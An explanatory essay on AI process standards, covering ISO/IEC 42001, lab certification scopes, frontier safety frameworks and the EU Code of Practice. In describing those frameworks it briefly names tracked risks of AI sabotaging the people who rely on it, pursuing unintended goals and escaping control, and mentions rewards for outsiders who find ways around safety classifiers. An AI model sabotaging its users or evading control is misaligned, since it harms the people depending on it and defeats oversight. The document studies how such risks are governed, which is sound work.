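# Process Standards in AI: How They Change the Work of Labs and Build Trust Between Labs and Governments

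## What a process standard is and what it is expected to do for AI

A process standard is a documented rule for how an organisation carries out and manages its work. A product standard, by contrast, sets the properties a finished product must have or the tests it must pass. For a company that builds an AI system to read chest X-rays, a product standard might require the system to find 95 percent of the pneumonia cases in a fixed set of images. A process standard might require the company to write its test plan before testing starts, have people outside the development team run the tests, name the manager who approves the release, and keep records of all this.

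Anyone with the images and the software can check the score, but checking the procedure requires going into the company, reading its files and talking to its staff. A company can also score 95 percent despite careless work, or carefully follow every step and still ship a system that misses sick patients.

Product standards work well where engineers agree on what to measure. The US federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C), according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). AI has few tests as settled as that. The institute, a British research body, points out that it is unclear what would make a dataset "representative" or a model "robust", and that some systems behave unexpectedly even after testing. A process standard avoids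 part of this problem because it can require a lab to search for dangerous behaviour, record what it finds and put a named person in charge of the decision before anyone knows what a safe score would be. But unless the standard also sets a threshold, the lab decides for itself how much risk to accept.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an official vocabulary of standardisation, defines a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results". Process standards deal with activities, setting requirements that establish a process's "fitness for purpose", according to Electropedia's *process standard* (2013). Product standards deal with results, but Electropedia's *product standard* (2013) notes that they sometimes include processing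 requirements too.

A handful of recognised bodies matter for AI:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards organisations and publishes standards for most industries.
- The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology.
- SC 42 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC that writes international standards for AI, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee for information technology, explains.
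- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm wrote the Wi-Fi and Ethernet protocols and also works on AI.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they write the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) uses a looser definition of "standard", borrowed from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, may publish a safety framework, which is its own procedure for finding dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. If no recognised body has approved the framework, it is a standard under this looser definition but not under Electropedia's.

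### Management systems, audits and certificates

Many of the best-known process standards describe a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews through which an organisation controls one aspect of its work, such as quality or environmental harm. The system can cover a single function or section rather than the whole organisation, according to *Management system*, a definition on the website of the EU's railway agency (ERA). So a lab's announcement that its management system meets a standard means little until one knows which part of the lab the system covers. A lab could include its commercial cloud service and leave out the team that trains new models.

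Some management system standards contain requirements, while others contain only recommendations. An organisation can claim to conform only to those with requirements. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* lists ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, among those with requirements. It also lists a guidance-only document, still in preparation, on the societal and ethical concerns that AI raises.

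An organisation needs evidence to support a claim that it conforms to a standard, and that evidence usually comes from an audit. An audit is a systematic check, against stated criteria, of whether the organisation does what the standard requires. An unmet requirement is called a nonconformity. In ISO's terms, an organisation auditing itself is a first-party audit, a customer auditing a supplier is a second-party audit, and an independent body auditing an organisation is a third-party audit.

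A third-party audit can lead to certification, which is written assurance from an independent body that an organisation or product meets a standard. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company cannot be "certified by ISO". Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. It is not compulsory, and an unaccredited body may do good work, but a government or rival lab reading its certificate lacks independent confirmation that the auditors were competent.

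Certification also differs from testing. In ISO's *conformity assessment*, testing means determining a characteristic of an object, usually in a laboratory, as with a blood test. Certifying a management system does not involve measuring the product in this way. An AI lab could hold a certificate even if its latest model performed badly on every safety test in use, provided the lab ran the tests, recorded the results and handled them as its procedures require.

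### Cihon's four kinds of standard

Peter Cihon wrote *Standards for AI Governance* as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The paper sorts standards by whether they govern a product or a process and by what incentives their adopters have. This helps to predict which standards companies will adopt on their own and which will need outside encouragement.

Adopters want to follow a network standard because others follow it. An enforced standard limits harm to others, and it needs outside rewards or penalties because each adopter would gain by ignoring it. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of standard, each shown here with one of Cihon's examples.

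| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE marking | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

No one has to send inspectors to enforce the Wi-Fi protocol, because a manufacturer that ignored it would sell laptops that could not join anyone's network. Companies follow ISO 9001 for a similar reason, since it makes the way they work consistent and familiar to foreign customers. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* reports that more than a million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. Many of them pay for certificates, but Cihon treats a certificate of this kind as a signal that gives a firm access to the network's benefits, rather than as a check needed to stop the firm from cheating.

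CE marking, which is a legal mark and not a standard, shows that a product meets European rules on safety, health and environmental protection. National regulators punish violations because a toymaker could otherwise save money by skipping the safety work and leaving families to bear the risk. ISO 14001 gives a firm a framework for reducing the environmental damage its operations do, so the firm pays for work that benefits its neighbours. Cihon reports that certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, but that firms still held more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, largely because a certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators.

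### Why enforced-process standards are the hardest to get

ISO 14001 shows that process standards can be enforced, but this takes more work than the other kinds of standard. Because the adopter bears the cost and others benefit, someone outside has to supply a reward or a penalty. What the adopter did is also hard for that outsider to see. A regulator can buy a toy and take it apart, but can't tell from a finished product that a review meeting was skipped. This is why ISO 14001 certification involves regular, intensive audits.

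Cihon also argues that the further a practice is from an ordinary sale, the fewer people can insist on a standard for it. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a process standard for managing safety over a vehicle's life, because safety regulations and import criteria require it. A lab that trains an experimental model for its own study has no customer or import inspector to demand a certificate. Cihon therefore judged that an enforced-process standard for safety in basic research was "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community".

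The AI standards under development in January 2019 fit that judgement. Cihon placed three IEEE projects in the enforced-process cell. They dealt with the handling of children's and students' data, the handling of employees' data, and the ethics of "nudging", in which a system steers people's choices. All three concerned what AI does to its users, and none set rules for how a lab should conduct risky research.

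### Three claims about trust

Cihon argues that creating, spreading and enforcing international standards can build trust among researchers, labs and states. This thesis contains at least three separate claims, and the evidence could support one and refute another.

The most modest expectation is that standards spread good practice. Cihon's main example is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. In 2017, firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for it. For AI, Cihon suggests starting with a checklist. Before beginning a project, researchers would record a precise specification of the system, the measures they have taken to make it robust, and how they will monitor and control it once it runs. The checklist could be built into the software, so that researchers have to address the safety risks before training can start. Cihon expects repeated use to make the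 checklist a habit and build a culture of responsibility.

That last step is far from certain. People also get used to filling in forms without thinking, and the number of certificates would be the same either way. The figures for ISO/IEC 27001 show that a process standard can be adopted across many countries, but they don't measure whether security improved in those 159 countries, which is the kind of evidence the claim about good practice needs.

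Cihon also argues that standards can help labs learn about one another's practices. Rival labs keep their research to themselves, and Cihon thinks complete openness would be a mistake because publishing an advanced system, or even reporting its capabilities, could create serious risks. The alternative is partial openness, an idea Cihon takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A lab that credibly commits to a public standard reveals something about its practices without handing over its models. A competitor might learn, for instance, that the lab tests for dangerous capabilities before each release and gives a named executive the power to stop the release.

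If no outsider checks whether a lab follows a standard, its competitors learn only that it promised to. The claim that standards give others information about a lab therefore depends much more on audits than the claim that they improve its practices. A lab could follow a standard faithfully in private and become safer, but no one else would have any new reason to trust it.

The third claim is that a first agreement makes later ones easier. Standards bodies give opponents a place to reconcile their views, and once opponents share definitions and measurements, they can build stronger agreements on them. Cihon cites as a precedent the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced. The AI equivalent might be a common method for measuring what a system can do that governments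 could use if they ever negotiate limits. ISO standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions already support the Paris climate agreement in roughly this way.

The Vienna Convention was a treaty between governments, not a voluntary standard, which weakens the ozone case as support for the claim. Cihon also gives another reason for the later success elsewhere in the same paper. US environmental regulation had already bound the chemical company DuPont, which then lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same rules. Commercial self-interest may explain much of the success that the claim credits to the earlier agreement.

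### What Cihon does not expect standards to do

Cihon makes fairly modest claims about how far process standards can reach. Market forces will not produce standards for fundamental research, for the reasons above, and Cihon found no precedent for standards on how scientists approach it. Existing safety standards for medical equipment, industrial robots and nuclear reactor software could be adapted, but they do not apply directly to cutting-edge research.

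Even a full set of AI standards would not be a complete solution. Cihon draws this lesson from ISO 14001, which led firms to spend substantial sums on cleaner practices but did not solve the world's larger environmental problems. Such a standard can improve how thousands of organisations work while the total harm remains large.

ISO describes the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, which came out after Cihon wrote, as a shift from maintaining processes to delivering results that a firm can track and demonstrate. This suggests that a well-kept management system had not been enough proof. AI labs would find that shift harder to make because, while a factory can measure its waste and emissions, nobody has an equally good way to measure the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon. For now, an AI standard has to rely more on procedure than its environmental counterpart does.

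## How an AI management system standard changes work inside an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main attempt so far to write down this sort of procedure for AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) identifies it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, from a frontier developer to a dental practice with a booking chatbot.

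The standard is short. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts the text unchanged, the main requirements (clauses 4 to 10) fill about twelve pages. Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risks, and Annex B gives 25 pages of advice on carrying them out.

### What the seven clauses require

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to decide what its management system will cover and to write down that scope. The organisation must first determine what its AI systems are for; whether it builds them, sells them or uses someone else's; which laws and competitive pressures affect them; who has a stake in how they behave; and whether climate change is relevant. If the scope covers only one division, "top management" in the rest of the standard means the people who run that division, so the company's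 chief executive may not be involved.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires those managers to adopt an AI policy and supply the people and money to carry it out. They must also give someone the authority to make sure the management system conforms to the standard and to report back to them on how well it works.

The organisation does most of its thinking under clause 6, on planning, which covers the risk and impact assessments described below. It also sets objectives for its use of AI and decides, for each one, what to do, who is responsible, when the work is due and how to judge the result.

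Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to work out what its staff need to know, make sure they know it and keep evidence that they do. The organisation must also control its documents, for example by numbering versions, so that nobody tests a new model against last year's plan.

Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. It must repeat the assessments at set intervals and when it proposes a significant change, and keep the results. It must also control relevant products and services from suppliers, such as another lab's model that it uses to build a chatbot.

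Under clause 9, on performance evaluation, the organisation then checks its own work by measuring how the system performs, conducting internal audits and having top managers review the findings. According to *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024), an article from the certification body Schellman, the auditors can be outsiders or employees, as long as they don't run the management system themselves. The managers' review has to consider trends, so five small failures of the same kind should be reported to them as a pattern.

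Under Clause 10, on improvement, an organisation that finds a nonconformity corrects it and deals with the consequences. It then looks for the cause, checks whether the same thing has gone wrong elsewhere, and later reviews whether the remedy worked.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), which saves established companies a lot of work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for an AI assistant. The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment, so it began by mapping the new requirements onto those. It could reuse its procedures for data management and cybersecurity. A young AI lab without such systems would have to build these systems and procedures from scratch.

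### Two assessments, with different starting points

The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own AI objectives. Staff identify what could help or hinder them, since ISO counts positive effects as risks too. They estimate the consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and the likelihood where they can. They then give each risk a level and compare it with the criteria the organisation has set for acceptable risk.

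The impact assessment starts with the people the system affects. It covers the consequences of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. Software that ranks job applicants might pose little risk to the company that sells it, because its customers are satisfied, but still keep a rejected applicant out of a career. The results feed into the risk assessment, so the company has to consider that applicant when it decides which risks to treat.

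Annex B suggests that the impact assessment consider whether the system affects anyone's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, or their human rights. It also suggests recording predictable failures, the demographic groups for which the system is suitable, and how people can oversee it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, provides fuller guidance on this assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among companion documents that include ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management.

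When a risk exceeds the criteria, the organisation writes a treatment plan with the controls it intends to use. Designated managers have to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. In many companies, people accept the remaining risk without noticing that they have made a decision.

### The controls and the Statement of Applicability

The 38 controls in Annex A fall into nine areas:

| Area | Number of controls | Example |
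|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a way to report concerns about an AI system |
| Resources | 5 | Record the computing resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Write a deployment plan and meet its requirements before deployment |
| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
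| Information for outsiders | 4 | Let people report harm that a system has done |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep systems to their intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among the companies involved |

An organisation chooses controls to suit its own risks and does not have to use all those in Annex A. It compares its choices with the annex to check for omissions, and adds controls from elsewhere if it needs them. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm that only uses software it has bought, for example, might reasonably exclude the controls on system design. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different controls, and a customer would need to read a company's statement to know which ones it applies.

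The controls in Annex A use "shall", but the guidance in Annex B uses only "should". A company that includes the deployment control must write a deployment plan and make sure that "appropriate requirements" are met. Only Annex B gives examples of these requirements, such as tests, performance targets and managers' signatures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation need not justify leaving this guidance out of its statement. If a system fails the company's own criteria, Annex B recommends reconsidering or managing the deficiencies, but nothing in the text obliges the company to cancel the release.

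### One release from start to finish

Suppose a company trains a language model that answers pharmacy customers' questions about medicines, and is preparing version 4. Its management system covers this product. Under its risk criteria, the company will not accept a known, untreated fault that could seriously injure someone.

A product manager and a pharmacist carry out the impact assessment. They notice that many customers write in Polish, but nobody has tested the model's dosage advice in that language. They try 200 questions in Polish, and in six answers the model gives an adult dose for a small child. The model clearly fails the company's criteria.

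The developers retrain the model, and the company adds a control. Before every release, a Polish-speaking pharmacist will check 200 randomly chosen dosage answers, and a single dangerous error will stop the release. The head of clinical content owns the control. The company records each check on a signed sheet, stores it with the other release documents, and adds the control to the Statement of Applicability. A director approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. Even if all 200 answers are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent.

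Version 4 passes and is released. Two months later, an internal auditor from the finance department picks three recent releases and asks for their sheets. Version 4.1 has no sheet, because the pharmacist was on holiday that week and the release manager had assumed that a minor update didn't need the check.

The auditor records a nonconformity. To fix the immediate problem, the pharmacist does the missing review and finds one dangerous answer, so the company switches off dosage advice in Polish and warns the pharmacies. The head of clinical content then looks for the cause and finds that the pharmacist had no deputy and that the release software let people publish a model without the sheet. The company trains a deputy and changes the software so that it blocks any release, however small, until someone uploads a completed sheet. It also looks for the same weakness elsewhere and finds that the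 person who checks allergy warnings has no deputy either. At the next audit, the auditor tries to publish a test version without a sheet, and the software blocks it. Top managers discuss the episode at their next review.

A team with no standard could have done much of this. A careful engineer might have thought of the Polish customers and asked a colleague to try a few questions. But with a deadline coming, that engineer would probably also have decided how many wrong answers were tolerable. Under the standard, the director makes that decision and signs for it. Without the standard, nobody from finance would ask for the sheet two months later. If someone did discover the skipped check, the organisation would probably reprimand the release manager without changing the software.

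The standard did not make anyone think of Polish, though. If the product manager and the pharmacist had missed it, the model would have given children adult doses even though the impact assessment was complete and the records were in order, and the auditor might well have found nothing wrong.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

Several large AI developers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Each certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, and the scopes differ a good deal:

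- Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024. According to AWS, it covers four services: Bedrock, through which customers use various AI models, Q Business, a workplace assistant, Textract, which reads documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A follow-up audit in November 2025 produced no findings.
- Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it. A help article from Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface.
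- The certificate for Microsoft 365 covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft. Another, which Microsoft obtained from the certification body Mastermind, covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- IBM's certificate covers its open-source Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, explain.
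- OpenAI's management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as an AI producer and provider, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.
- Google Cloud also holds a certificate. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, reports that it covers parts of Google's AI operations.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 scope is the broadest on this list and one of the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the audits that apply to each product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. It has columns for two other ISO/IEC standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001, so customers have to work out for themselves whether the scope covers a given product. The scope's wording also doesn't make clear whether it covers a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

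None of these descriptions mentions experimental research. Amazon's list of four services is much easier to check than a phrase like "products and models", but it doesn't cover how the company develops anything else. A certificate also doesn't show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards such as EN 18286.

*LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025. The well-known names on the list show that big developers find a certificate worth having, but not how common certification is among the thousands of smaller companies that build or use AI.

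### Can procedures create a safety culture?

The pharmacy company found its skipped check and fixed the causes. It would be safer still if its staff did the checks because they cared about the answers, and kept looking for problems that the procedures didn't cover. Cihon argues that standards can encourage this kind of culture in four ways, citing work on institutions by the sociologist W. Richard Scott and others.

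Standards state expectations, so a lab that adopts a transparency standard commits itself to the view that transparency matters. ISO/IEC 42001 makes expectations known inside the organisation by requiring staff to know the AI policy and the consequences of not conforming. A written rule helps a junior tester who wants to object when a manager proposes skipping a review, and objecting gets easier when the manager's own boss has signed the policy. However, staff may all have heard of a policy without reading it.

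Cihon argues that a lab that adopts an international standard acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in what it does internally. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to identify those outsiders and what they require of it, and the annexes add channels for reporting harm and raising concerns. Annex B recommends that staff be able to raise concerns anonymously, with protection against reprisals. The company still decides which of the outsiders' requirements it will address.

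The part of Cihon's argument about repetition depends most on the people involved. By the tenth review, the Polish-speaking pharmacist might be very good at spotting bad answers, or might only be skimming them. The pharmacist signs the same sheet either way, so an internal audit that looks for missing sheets would catch a skipped review but not a careless one.

The last route is to build the rules into tools, as in Cihon's example of software that makes researchers address safety risks before they can train a model. The pharmacy company's blocked release works the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require such a block, but it gives a company a reason to build one after a check has failed. Building rules into tools is probably the most reliable way to change what people do, because it works even when they are in a hurry, though it is less clear that it changes what they believe.

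Cihon also suggests two things outside the procedures that could help. Product teams that already know how to work with standards could work more closely with researchers, and campaigners could reward responsible labs with a better reputation and easier access to talented staff.

This theory is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it from AI companies. *CORTEX* (2025), which reviews the standard and proposes a different way to rate AI risks, cites research by Biroğul that links adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 to better organisational practices in ethical AI governance. That supports the claim that the standard can improve management. To show that it also changes culture, researchers would need different evidence, such as staff in certified labs reporting more problems or stopping more releases than they did before certification.

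### The case against the standard, and the reply

The most serious criticism is that ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable level of risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The pharmacy company decided that one dangerous answer in 200 was too many. A competitor could set its limit at ten in 200, document the decision and also conform. *CORTEX* adds that the standard has no technical classification of how AI systems fail and no score for how exposed a particular system is. Two companies could therefore find the same fault, give it different names and risk levels, and never discover that they shared it.

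A company also chooses the scope of its management system. It must put this choice in writing, but the standard does not require the scope to include the company's most dangerous AI system.

Another worry is that a company could meet the standard only on paper. Of the 38 controls in Annex A, 25 require the organisation to document something, and Sajewski ends the advice to prospective clients with a tip to "document everything". IBM completed its certification in under three months with no nonconformities. Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, present this as a sign of mature governance. It might be, but an undemanding standard would produce the same result.

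This criticism goes too far if it means that paperwork alone is enough to conform to the standard. Clause 8 requires the organisation to put its controls into practice and monitor whether they work, and clause 9 requires internal audits to check this. A company with perfect files but no reviews would violate the standard, though whether anyone would catch it depends on the auditors.

Defenders of the standard also have a reasonable explanation for why it sets no risk threshold. No single threshold could suit both a dental practice's booking chatbot and a model that might help someone build a weapon, so a standard for every kind of organisation has to let others set it. A regulator can do so through the law, and a frontier developer can use the capability thresholds in its safety framework. The standard then provides the people, records and checks needed to apply the threshold.

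Others defend the standard because AI changes quickly. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told CEPA that rigid regimes like the EU's AI Act struggle to keep pace, while standards gave the company structure for managing AI-specific risks. Gauthier and Leist point out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a company needs to manage its risks throughout development and use. These are good reasons to want a process standard, but they do less to show that one is enough, because a well-organised company can still choose to accept a great deal of risk on other people's behalf.

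*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the certificate covers a process, not any particular system, and few dispute this. Bologa agrees, but still calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's first global trust mark because it gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has looked at how the certified company manages AI.

ISO/IEC 42001's biggest contribution may be that a company has to write down how much risk it will accept, so its employees and auditors can hold it to that limit. Outsiders benefit less, because the standard does not require the company to publish its risk criteria and lets it decide who else may see the results of an impact assessment. A rival lab or a government could read the certificate and still not know whether the limit was one or ten dangerous answers in every 200.

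## How frontier developers' safety frameworks work as process standards

A frontier developer's safety framework publishes the level of danger at which the company has to change what it is doing, which ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company keep private. Anthropic was the first to publish a framework, in September 2023, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

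These frameworks work like process standards because much of their text specifies who must do what, when, and with what records. However, no standards body approves them. Each company writes its own, judges itself against it and can rewrite it. The frameworks also cover more of a lab's work than the ISO certificates appear to, because they include some models that the lab uses only internally.

### From a named danger to a published decision

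The developer first names the capabilities that worry it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two entries for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that sabotages the people who rely on it, and one for AI that automates research.

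Developers then set thresholds for each capability. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold describes an AI system that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A test score alone can't show whether a model meets this threshold. If a model correctly answers 80 percent of a set of questions about growing viruses, someone still has to judge whether it would significantly help such a graduate to make and use a weapon.

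The framework also sets when the company must assess risks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The rule on internal use matters because a lab may use a model for months before customers see it.

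A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a model at the High level, and during development too for a model at the Critical level. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic maintains a set of safeguards called ASL-3. These include classifiers (smaller AI models that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

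The frameworks also specify who decides what to do with a model after it is assessed. At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

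Finally, Anthropic publishes its reasoning with the sensitive parts removed. It must disclose that it has removed something, and at least 200 employees get the full text, so some people inside the company can tell whether the public version is misleading.

OpenAI went through part of this procedure in public in August 2026. Tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, showed large advances in coding and hacking within a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI made this announcement without having shown that Astra had reached that level. It has since released models under the Astra name, so the threshold can hold up a release without banning it.

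### One capability, four thresholds

The frameworks differ most visibly on AI that automates AI research. Developers worry about this capability because it could speed up the development of all the others, leaving less time to prepare for each.

For comparison, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese developer, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. The table gives Google DeepMind's thresholds from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Version 3.1 (2026) has since merged this subject with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

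| Developer | Threshold for automated AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Closer monitoring of internal AI development, security research, and outside review of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: AI fully automates research, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
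| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | AI progress accelerates substantially, or AI fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Review of a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yellow and red lines for uncontrolled AI research | Yellow: controlled deployment with stronger safeguards. Red: suspension |

If AI cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models from 20 weeks to 10, the pace would have doubled and Anthropic would probably have met its threshold. OpenAI would not reach the speed part of its Critical threshold until the time fell to four weeks. One lab could therefore truthfully report that it had crossed its most serious threshold for research, while another in the same position truthfully reported that it had not.

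Even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two normal years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. But AI might only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude this case, and acknowledged in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

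Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing of 10 November, which the company made as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, since the safety documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

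METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, so other researchers can't fully check the figure. The figure alone also doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because METR compared progress with the year before, while the threshold compares it with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to research.

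### From company policy to law

Governments began to make these frameworks a shared expectation at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

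Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese companies later made similar promises, including to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not join the second round of Chinese promises. Chinese models have meanwhile become more of a concern. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported in August that several had crossed a key threshold in Concordia AI's risk monitoring.

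The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Until there is a European harmonised standard, developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the labs' private procedure into a common one. A company that signs it must write a framework, define tiers of risk, test its models against them and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also cover four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

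OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. OpenAI brought the subject back there in another form, as a risk tier for harmful manipulation, because an outside rule required it.

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Imagine that a lab's new model turns out to be very good at writing software that breaks into hospital computers:

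- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research. They have to manage it and deal with any serious incident.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and watches how they handle the risk. This person should not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** comes from internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones. They tell the board, or another independent body, whether the lab's way of managing the risk is adequate.
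- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or similar body, which supervises the whole arrangement.

The head of research can't leave the hospital problem to a safety team, but other people also judge whether the solution is good enough. Banks have long split the work in a similar way. Under the Code, a company that follows the detailed version can presume that it has fulfilled the measure, and other companies can show that a different arrangement works.

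Anthropic's policy gives more responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out and receives reports of breaches. Staff can report breaches to someone else instead, and the company commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. But the policy does not bar the officer from also running research.

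The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Code is voluntary, a developer would be fined for breaking the Act, and a company that refuses to sign the Code still has to show that it complies with the Act.

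California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

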